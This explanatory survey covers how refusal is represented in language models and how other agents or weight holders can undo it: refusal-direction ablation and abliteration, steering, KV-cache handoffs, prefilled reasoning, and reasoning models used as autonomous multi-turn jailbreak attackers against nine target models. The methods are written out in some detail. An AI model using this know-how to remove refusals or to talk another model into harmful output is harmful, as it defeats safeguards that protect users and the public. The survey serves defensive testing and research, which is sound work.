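# How well a model's refusals survive steering by another AI agent, and which training protects them

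## How refusal works inside a model and how another agent can reach it

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Chat models are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Refusal is the trained behaviour of declining a harmful request, such as one for help with a bomb or a phishing email. The familiar threat to refusal is a person with a clever prompt. Other models are now a threat too, because coding assistants delegate reading to cheaper helper models, routers move a conversation from one model to another, and agents from several vendors share a chat channel. An agent in such a system can send text, as a person can, but it may also be able to hand over or alter the numbers that a model computes internally. Whether refusal holds depends a good deal on which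 of these the agent can do.

### Where refusal comes from

A base model has learned to continue text but has had no particular training in refusing requests. Refusal comes mostly from the next stage, post-training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) describes the usual training data as harmful prompts, each paired with a safe refusal for the model to imitate. The small open model OLMo-2 1B barely refuses in its base version, but has a working refusal mechanism after its developers fine-tune it on example answers.

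Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, post-trained three base models themselves, so their figures show what post-training adds. They tried plain supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack, on 420 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Some of these were plain requests and others were jailbreaks, which disguise or reframe a request to get past refusal. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and they measured it as the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from the XSTest benchmark that the model turned down. Each cell below gives the attack success rate and then over-refusal, in percent.

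| Post-training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Every method lowered the attack success rate, but nearly every one also increased over-refusal. Gemma trained with reasoning was the one clear exception. After plain fine-tuning, Llama refused six in ten harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to a third of the harmful ones. The low attack success rates also depend on the prompt set. The preference-trained Llama model had a rate of 1.2 percent on StrongREJECT, but 21.8 percent on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak.

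Some studies report a refusal rate instead, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edits models to remove their refusal and then counts how many of 972 harmful prompts, none of which played a part in the editing, they still refuse. One cannot get the attack success rate by subtracting this number from 100. An answer may neither refuse nor contain anything harmful, because it is garbled or evasive or simply useless. (Automatic judges sort most of these cases, and they make mistakes.)

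Trained refusal is one kind of guardrail, a safeguard against harmful output. An operator can also run a filter outside the chat model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 2, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. An attack that switches off refusal inside the chat model does not affect such a filter. But if the filter blocks every harmful answer, an operator who tests only the whole system will not find out whether the chat model itself refuses anything. Labunets lists further layers around a model, including monitoring, access controls and keeping the weights confidential. The weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, the trained refusal is included, but the new owner has no filter unless they choose to run one.

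### What a model computes as it processes a prompt

A transformer, the design behind the chat models discussed here, turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vectors it computes on the way are its activations. OLMo-2 1B has 16 layers, and each vector has 2,048 numbers. A layer does not replace the vector that comes in. It computes something from it and adds the result back, so that every token has a running total which goes from the bottom of the stack to the top. This running total is the residual stream. With x for the total at one token, a layer makes two additions:

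x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token separately. After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer only adds to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. An outsider who adds a vector at some layer therefore uses the same channel as the model's own components, and nothing marks the added vector as foreign to the later layers.

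To attend to earlier tokens, a model computes and stores a key and a value for each token at every layer. Later tokens use the key to find the token and take information from the value. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's work in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. During decode, it writes the answer, using the cache and adding the keys and values of each new token. Prefill takes more computation as prompts get longer, so operators store caches, reuse them and move them between machines. When the answer begins, almost everything the model retains from the prompt is in the cache.

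The model's own processing of the request, rather than a separate set of rules, determines whether the answer opens with an apology or with instructions. Baser and colleagues note from earlier work that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of the answer. There are therefore two obvious ways to interfere. Someone can supply the first words of the answer so that the model continues from them, which is called prefilling (this is different from the prefill phase). Or someone can supply a cache that the model did not compute.

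### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the residual stream itself. Research on steering models by adding vectors already existed; their contribution was to show how much of refusal hangs on one such vector. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after the end of each instruction, where the model has the whole request and has not yet started to answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

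r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Differences in topic and phrasing between individual prompts largely average out, leaving the difference between the two groups. The subtraction gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position. The team tested the candidates on a further 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusal while disturbing other behaviour least. Calling it a refusal vector is partly a convenience, because the team cautioned in a preview post of April 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a person could interpret.

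Two operations use the direction. Activation steering adds a multiple of it to an activation h, where the number α sets the strength and the sign:

h′ = h + αr

Directional ablation removes the part of h that lies along the direction. For this r has to have length 1, and r · h is the dot product, which measures how much of r there is in h:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the refusal direction is r = (1, 0). The first number is then the strength of the refusal signal, and the second stands for everything else. Steering with α = −2 adds (−2, 0) and gives (1, 1), which weakens the signal but doesn't remove it. Ablation computes r · h = 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 and subtracts 3r, which gives (0, 1) and removes the signal entirely. If a more blatant request had produced (5, 1), the same steering would leave (3, 1), which is the signal the first request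 had before steering. Ablation would again leave (0, 1), because it subtracts however much of the signal is present instead of a fixed amount. Steering can also add the signal. Adding 3r to a harmless request at (0, 1) gives (3, 1), which in this toy model is the same activation that a harmful request produces.

Arditi and colleagues add the vector only at the layer it came from, but they ablate it at every layer and every token, because otherwise a later layer could restore the signal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablating it gives evidence that it is necessary.

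Ablation can also go into the weights. Take each matrix W whose output the model adds to the residual stream, and replace it with

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The matrix can then no longer write along r. In the toy example, a component that used to write (3, 1) now writes (0, 1), whatever the prompt. Arditi and colleagues show that this edit is mathematically equivalent to ablating the activations during each run. Practitioners call this permanent edit abliteration.

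### How much one direction controls

The 2024 experiments covered 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Without interference, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench collection. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a typical refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 percent, and the share that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe fell from 97 to 15 percent. At least 14 of the 100 answers after ablation were therefore labelled safe but contained no typical refusal phrase, which the refusal rate alone would not show.

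Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless instructions that they normally answer. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) gives figures for three other models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding the direction reduced the share of harmless prompts they answered from 99 to 100 percent to 0, 3 and 1.5 percent, respectively. Subtracting it on harmful prompts raised attack success from 0, 2 and 4 percent to 80, 85 and 83 percent.

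The weight edit did about as well. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, editing Qwen 7B raised attack success from 7.0 to 79.2 percent. The edited Llama-2 7B reached only 22.6 percent with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, but 79.9 percent without it. The larger Llama-2 models showed the same pattern, with the 70-billion version at 4.4 percent with the prompt and 62.9 percent without it. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edit removes trained refusal but leaves the ability to follow instructions intact, so a prompt telling the model to avoid harmful content still has an effect. The 22.6 percent is therefore weak evidence of how well Llama-2's training held up, and anyone who holds the weights can delete the prompt.

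The edit also did not make the models noticeably worse at other things. Llama-3 70B's score went from 79.9 to 79.8 on the knowledge test MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, fell more, by 2.3 points. Arditi and colleagues estimated that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than five dollars.

Refusal seems to depend so heavily on one vector partly because of the training data. Labunets points out that refusals in such data tend to open the same way, with something like "I'm sorry". The training loss on that first token pushes the model's last-layer activations towards the vector for the same word on every harmful prompt, whatever its topic, and this repeated push leaves a shared direction. The evidence comes from one small model, and the match is partial. Arditi and colleagues also found the direction in base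 models, before any training on refusals. Pre-training may teach a model to tell harmful text from harmless text, and post-training may then teach it to respond to the harmful kind with an apology.

In steering experiments by Cheng and colleagues, about a tenth of the connections between a model's components were enough to carry 85 percent of the steering effect. Freezing the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, reduced the effect by only 8.83 percent on average. Freezing the attention values, the content that tokens pass along, reduced it by 64 percent. Steering mostly changes what the later layers receive from each token and hardly changes how much they draw on each one. A single direction may not fully account for refusal in every model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for different categories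 of refusal, and *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating one direction is not enough to suppress refusal in Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters and above.

### Four kinds of access

Another agent can use a direction only if it has access to the model's activations, which most agents don't. Below, "target model" means the model that answers and whose refusals are being studied.

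| Access | What the other agent can change | Who has it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The words in the target model's context | Any user, tool or agent that can send it a message |
| Shared internal state | The stored state from which the target model continues | Agents and serving systems that pass KV caches instead of text |
| Live activations | The vectors at chosen layers during a run | Whoever controls the software that runs the model |
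| Weights | The model itself, permanently | Anyone who downloads an open model; insiders and thieves for a closed one |

Most agents communicate through text, and they produce a lot of it. Baser and colleagues cite a coding run in which eight agents exchanged 2,482 messages in six hours. An agent with this access can argue, pretend, rephrase and try again for far longer than a person would. If the interface allows prefilling, it can also write the start of the target model's answer. The target still computes its own activations from everything it receives, so its trained refusal at least operates under the conditions developers trained it for.

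Shared state takes that away. Agents share state to save computation, since a model that receives a finished KV cache need not process the same context again. Passing context between models in this form is called a latent handoff, and the model that supplies the cache is the source model. *KVMARK* (2026) observes that if all the agents have the same architecture, one agent's cache fits the attention layers of the next and can be passed directly. If the two copies have been trained differently, though, the same numbers may not have the same effect in both. A handoff between different models needs a mapper, a learned translation from one model's cache to the other's. NVIDIA has published a mapper for models of different sizes within a family. According to Baser and colleagues, it keeps 73 to 98 percent of the target model's accuracy and makes prefill 2.7 to 25 times faster.

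Large serving systems routinely move caches between servers that run the same model, but handoffs between different models are newer. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) lists several research designs, including LatentMAS, where agents share a KV cache as working memory, and Baser and colleagues report that mapped prefill is beginning to appear as a hosted service. They expect it to be used in cascades, where a small model escalates a hard request to a large one, and in delegation. Their example of delegation is a coding assistant whose main model has had thorough safety testing. The main model sends a cheaper subagent to read a web page, gets back the subagent's cache, and writes its answer without having processed the page itself. If the main model's refusal depends on its own processing, the earlier safety tests may no longer apply.

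Changing live activations requires control of the running model, and Cheng and colleagues note that refusal steering needs white-box access, meaning access to the weights. So nearly the same people can steer a model as can edit its weights. Steering is harder to find afterwards, because it leaves the weights file unchanged and can be on for one request and off for the next. A company that offered customers a steering control on a hosted model would let them steer without having the weights, and would have to test for refusal steering.

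Labunets writes that a model's weights can get out through open release, an insider, theft, or a sufficiently capable adversary. Young writes that abliteration then requires only a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor, and that automated tools are freely available. In a later comment under the Arditi team's preview post, the project's supervisor counts about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in the name, three of them with more than 100,000 downloads.

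A hosted model and an open-weight model therefore call for different tests. On a hosted model, live activations and weights stay out of reach as long as the operator's security holds. Tests should check whether another agent can wear down refusal with text and, if the system accepts caches, whether refusal survives context that the model did not process itself. External filters count as part of the operator's defence here. The publisher of an open-weight model has to assume that somebody will try to edit it and will run it without the filter and the system prompt. Tests should measure how much refusal remains after an edit that takes a given amount of effort, and how capable the edited model still is. Young states that the remaining refusal depends on the search budget and does not measure how hard removal would be for an attacker with a larger budget.

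The Arditi team defended publishing their method partly because the base models behind all 13 chat models were already public, so anyone could have a version without refusal training. That argument is fair for those model families, but weaker when a developer releases only the chat version, because the edit then produces a version that was not available before.

Open weights also matter to operators of hosted models. A de-aligned model, a copy whose refusal training someone has removed, will write persuasive arguments for a harmful request without objecting, and it can serve as the source model in a latent handoff. Baser and colleagues consider a deployer who unknowingly adopts an untrusted source model. The attacker then doesn't need access to the target model's weights and activations, which remain secure.

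## Whether a single direction controls refusal

Training a model to keep refusing when one direction is ablated protects it only if no other direction can switch refusal off. Otherwise, if the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can find another direction and use that instead. An operator who monitors only one direction for tampering could likewise miss an attack that uses another. A tester who sees a model still refuse after one ablation can't tell whether the model is robust or the direction was badly chosen.

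Researchers still dispute how many directions control refusal. In each of their 13 models, Arditi and colleagues found one vector that did, while *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists later studies that found cones, several orthogonal directions or a more distributed representation. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because one direction can be enough to control refusal without being the only one that can. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction is usually enough, and it can be any of many.

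### One dimension is enough for safety refusals

Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions t with which one can reliably induce and suppress it. Control should improve as directions are added up to t, and hardly improve after that. Instead of one direction they use a subspace, which contains all combinations of k directions, and ablation removes everything that lies in it:

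h′ = (I − P) h

Here P is the projection onto the subspace and I is the identity matrix. When k = 1, this is the ordinary ablation of a single direction.

In tests that removed one, two, three or five dimensions from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single direction came close to the best result in both models, and further dimensions added little. An answer counted as a success only if it was also coherent. In Qwen, removing three or more dimensions began to damage the text. The directions were extracted from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with three standard statistical methods. All three methods produced working directions for Qwen, and two did for Llama.

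Refusals unrelated to safety were harder to remove. Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, and then tried to remove that refusal by ablating five dimensions. This had little effect in Llama. In Qwen it changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. Ablating the directions taken from safety refusals also had little effect on these instructed refusals. However, the safety directions came from prompts alone, while the others came from prompts with a complete answer attached, so the extraction method may explain some of the gap.

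A refusal rule in the system prompt may not preserve a model's refusals. The edited Llama-2 models kept refusing under their default system prompt. But in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, one direction still suppressed refusals when the prompt told the model to decline harmful queries. Only an instruction to refuse every request worked, and that would make a model unusable in deployment.

### Many directions will do

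Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking the usual difference in means. They trained a vector so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless prompts, and ablating it would make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its answers to harmless ones. The learned vectors removed refusal about as well as the difference in means, and they caused a 40 percent smaller drop in TruthfulQA scores on average.

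The team then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A refusal cone consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0,

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another and every direction in the cone controls refusal. The weights λ cannot be negative, because a vector that points backwards would work against refusal. The team drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the cones grew, and this happened faster in small Qwen models than in large ones. A larger model may simply have more room, since the residual stream has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion version and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion version.

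Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one direction, the activations in later layers also lost some of a second, perpendicular direction, because the layers in between are not linear. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose as more of these directions were ablated together, and with four or more it was higher than when the single mean difference was ablated. Ablating several mean differences from different layers did not produce this gain. The team acknowledges that the search may have missed other kinds of mechanisms, because they trained all the directions towards the same target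 answers.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a separate direction for each of 11 reasons for refusing, including hate speech, missing information and requests that exceed the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse at least 92 percent of harmful prompts and at least 93 percent of harmless ones. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. Some directions produced warnings about the law, while others produced a remark that the model has no body or a short statement that it did not understand.

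Ablation gave a less uniform picture. The figures below are the share of previously refused prompts that the model stopped refusing, in percent.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective single category | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The mixture is still a single vector. One vector computed from a broader set of prompts removes four fifths of Gemma's refusals, but a tester who computed the direction from only one category would have concluded that they were quite robust.

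In these experiments, removing any one of many refusal directions is enough to weaken refusal, so having many directions mostly doesn't give a defender backups. Some real backups may exist, however. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until something suppresses the earlier refusal features. Young adds that a representation with several dimensions does not prove that an attacker has to remove several, and that removing each further direction reduces the model's capacity somewhat.

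### What a steering vector acts through

Cheng and colleagues found that a model's later layers largely treat different steering directions alike, so different directions can have the same effect. For both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they obtained three steering vectors: a mean difference, a vector trained to make the desired text more likely, and a vector trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced which connections between the model's components carried each vector's effect. These sets of connections overlapped by about 90 percent or more, and the set found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. A random set twice as large carried less than a tenth of the effect.

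Freezing experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that a steering vector acts largely through the attention values and hardly through the attention scores. Its contribution to the values is the same for every prompt except in scale, and the attention heads in later layers write this contribution back into the residual stream. The MLPs also receive the added vector directly. Steering lost 47 percent of its effect on average when the team removed the vector's direct contribution to the values, and 45 percent when they removed its direct contribution to the MLPs.

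The fixed contributions can be translated into the model's vocabulary. For one head in Gemma, the translation included words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even with a steering vector that itself translated into gibberish. Researchers could set 85 to 96 percent of a steering vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, a vector with only nine of its 3,072 numbers left lost about 5 percent of its attack success on StrongREJECT.

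Low similarity between two refusal directions is poor evidence that a defence has separated two mechanisms, because both directions may affect the same attention values and MLPs a few layers later. The study compared vectors at only one layer in each model, so vectors added at other layers may act through different components.

### Why the zero point matters

Ablation sets the refusal signal to zero, on the assumption that zero means "no refusal". The toy example in the previous section fit this assumption because it placed a harmless request at (0, 1). *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that real activations often lie far from zero, and that harmless requests have their own typical level along the refusal direction. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the level from which to measure refusal.

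Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, r for their difference μ₊ − μ₋, and r̂ for r scaled to length 1. Their edit is

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + (r̂ · μ₋) r̂ + αr

The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third restores the level of an average harmless request, and the last adds refusal in proportion to α, with α = 1 giving the level of an average harmful request. Suppose activations average (4, 1) on harmless requests and (7, 1) on harmful ones, so the first coordinate lies along the refusal direction, and a particular harmful request gives (8, 2). Ablation changes this to (0, 2), which is 4 below the harmless average in the first coordinate, while the harmful average is only 3 above it. The affine edit with α = 0 gives (4, 2), which is within the model's usual range.

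Marshall and colleagues tested the edit on ten open models, the largest of which was Llama 3 70B. The edit controlled refusal more reliably than adding a vector did, because its effect depended less on how harmful the prompt already was. Control was still incomplete in some models. The clearest evidence for the offset came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. After plain ablation, it responded to a harmful request with strings of digits and fragments, but with the offset it answered the same request fluently. A tester who used only plain ablation could have mistaken the nonsense for resistance.

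### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two tokens in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, the activations clustered by whether the model refused. They took a harmfulness direction from the first token and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests.

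To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence because "No" is also a refusal word. In replies under their LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words rather than a decision to decline. A push towards refusal words would not explain the change to "Certainly" under the harmfulness direction.

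It is less clear where in the network the two signals separate. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the signals' directions closely aligned around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extracted the directions differently and found them strongly opposed in early layers of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models. Both papers found the directions close to independent in the late layers.

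Jailbreaks exploit this gap in different ways. In the experiments of Chua and colleagues, prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. Prompts rewritten by another model suppressed the harm signal instead, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. Both signals returned after the model had started writing its harmful answer, strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks and moderately for the code attack.

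An operator can use the harm signal to detect harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, which classifies requests by the model's activations at the last instruction token. On persuasive jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter. The harm signal also remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful instructions. However, the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does, so a detector built on one category may miss another.

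### Refusing because the model does not know

Models also decline questions they cannot answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts that they built. The prompts in one set might all ask for contact details, for example. One asks about a person who does not exist, so the model lacks the knowledge, and another asks for a real person's private number, so the model should decline on safety grounds. Each of these two has a nearly identical partner that the model should answer. The team used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a version of each with extra refusal training.

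The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with an accuracy of only 0.58 to 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. The difference between the two kinds became visible only in the last layers, where knowledge refusals were associated with words about availability and safety refusals with words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. They kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the pattern may be less clear in borderline cases.

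Because of this overlap, an edit that removes safety refusals may also make a model more likely to invent an answer, and training that strengthens refusal in general may make the model decline questions it could have answered. Son and colleagues expect such side effects but did not measure them.

### Written reasoning as a second carrier

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. The answer depends on this text as well as on the activations from the prompt, so refusal can persist in the text after someone has changed the activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 harmful requests, all of which the model normally refuses. They steered against refusal and varied what happened to the chain of thought.

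| Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction from the end of the instruction | Original | 39% |
| Direction from the end of the reasoning | Original | 43% |
| Direction from the end of the instruction | Removed | 70% |
| Direction from the end of the instruction | Regenerated under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

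The model resisted most of the steering when its original reasoning was left in place. It had written that reasoning, which supported refusing, before the intervention, and it read it again while composing the answer. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, the new text supported complying and so weakened refusal instead of protecting it. Even an unsteered model given this new reasoning produced harmful answers to almost half of the requests.

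The 70 percent figure is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues report no run in which they removed the reasoning without also steering the model, so part of the increase may come from removing the reasoning alone. They also did not test whether particular steps in the reasoning cause the refusal. Their automatic judge agreed with human labels on 86 percent of 50 sampled answers. The gap between 39 and 94 percent is too wide for the judge's errors to explain, but it comes from one model.

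The added resistance does little against an attacker who controls the running model, since they can steer from the start and let the model write new reasoning. It matters more when the reasoning is already fixed. The 48 percent figure applies to a different attacker, who cannot access the activations but can insert text where the target model's own reasoning would normally go. Other agents can do this if the agent framework passes chains of thought from one model to another or allows prefilled reasoning.

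### What a defender may assume

For an open-weight chat model, it is safest to assume that one well-chosen vector removes most refusals of harmful requests, unless tests on that particular model show otherwise. Such tests are needed because findings on Qwen models differ. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* describes these models as robust, with a deep understanding of the text that persists after specific refusal directions are ablated, but Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough in Qwen2.5-3B.

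An attacker may not use the direction the defence was built around. After any defensive training, the tester should extract the directions again from the new model, use prompts from many categories, include directions learned by gradient descent, and repeat the ablation with an offset if the output becomes nonsense. If the model still refuses after all of these tests, that is some evidence that refusal no longer depends on a single direction.

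The operator of a hosted model can reasonably expect to still detect a harm signal in many cases where refusal has failed, and can act on it from outside the model. The publisher of open weights cannot count on anyone running such a detector. In either case, the chain of thought needs the same protection as the system prompt, so no other agent should be able to write it.

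## Testing whether one model can talk another out of refusing

An agent that can only send text has to find wording that gets the target model to answer, and it sees only the target's replies. Against such an agent, some models refuse nearly every time, while others comply with most requests.

### What the 97 percent counts

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether four reasoning models could persuade nine target models to answer harmful requests. They had Grok 3 generate 70 requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime and poisons, and checked them by hand. The attacker's system prompt contained one request, a list of persuasive techniques and advice on handling refusals. They told the target only to be a helpful assistant. The two models then talked for ten turns without human involvement. The target could see the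 whole conversation but not the attacker's private reasoning. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 each scored all 25,200 answers from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, so they scored some of their own answers.

The article's headline success rate is 97.14 percent, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counts as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced at least one answer with the top score. This is a very generous way to count. If each of 36 conversations had only an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98 percent.

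The rates for individual models are also shares of requests. An attacker counts as successful on a request if it succeeded against any of the nine targets, and a target counts as failing if any of the four attackers succeeded against it. The article's main text gives rates for seven targets, leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Model | Role | Requests with a top score (of 70) | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
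| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 | 90.0 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 50 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 50 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 | 61.4 |
| o4-mini | Target | 24 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 23 | 32.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 | 2.9 |

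These figures don't measure the chance that a single conversation succeeds. For GPT-4o, that chance could be anywhere from 15 percent, if only one attacker succeeded on each of the 43 requests, to 61 percent, if all four attackers succeeded on the same ones. Only 7.89 percent of individual answers on cybercrime and 2.31 percent on drugs received the top score, but these shares include the harmless small talk of the early turns. Success rates should be closer to the table for someone who can restart the conversation and switch attackers, and lower for one misbehaving agent in one conversation.

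The scoring was strict. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that when the team rescored the Gemini 2.5 Flash outputs on another group's more lenient scale, the share with the top score rose from 3.1 to 5.7 percent. The three judges agreed only moderately on exact scores, but their average closely matched the researchers' own ratings of 100 answers. The team could not check whether all the harmful instructions would work.

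### What made the attacks succeed

The targets rarely gave harmful answers when the team sent them the 70 requests directly. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most answers with the top harm score, on three of the 70 requests. Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average harm score here, at 0.457, but was by far the most resistant model in conversation. Testing with direct requests alone would have made it look like one of the weaker models.

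Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the attacker's reasoning ability is essential. They base this on a run in which the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering. The run covered ten of the requests, and only four of 900 answers got the top score. One model is thin support for a general claim. Reasoning was also not enough for Qwen3 235B, which reasons but had a lower average harm score than DeepSeek-V3 (0.55 versus 0.885). Qwen3 often announced its strategy to the target, and sometimes it confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

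The attackers' own safety training also hindered the attacks. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had obtained harmful material, refused to go on and withdrew from the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop asking. Grok 3 Mini, by contrast, kept pressing for more detail. A model with its safety training removed would presumably not withdraw, so these results may underestimate what an attacker with open weights can do.

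The attackers were only partly autonomous. They planned and wrote their own messages, but they mostly used techniques that the researchers had listed for them, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose. When the system prompt contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear able to succeed. So the experiment gives no reason to expect that ordinary agents will start talking each other out of refusing without detailed instructions from someone.

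Counting only refusals would have missed some of the harm. Grok 3 attached a disclaimer to 60 percent of its answers, for example that the content was fictional, and a judge that looks for cautious wording could mistake such an answer for a refusal. Counting refusals could also overstate the harm, because Claude 4 Sonnet refused in only half of its turns but gave an answer with the top harm score on just two of the 70 requests.

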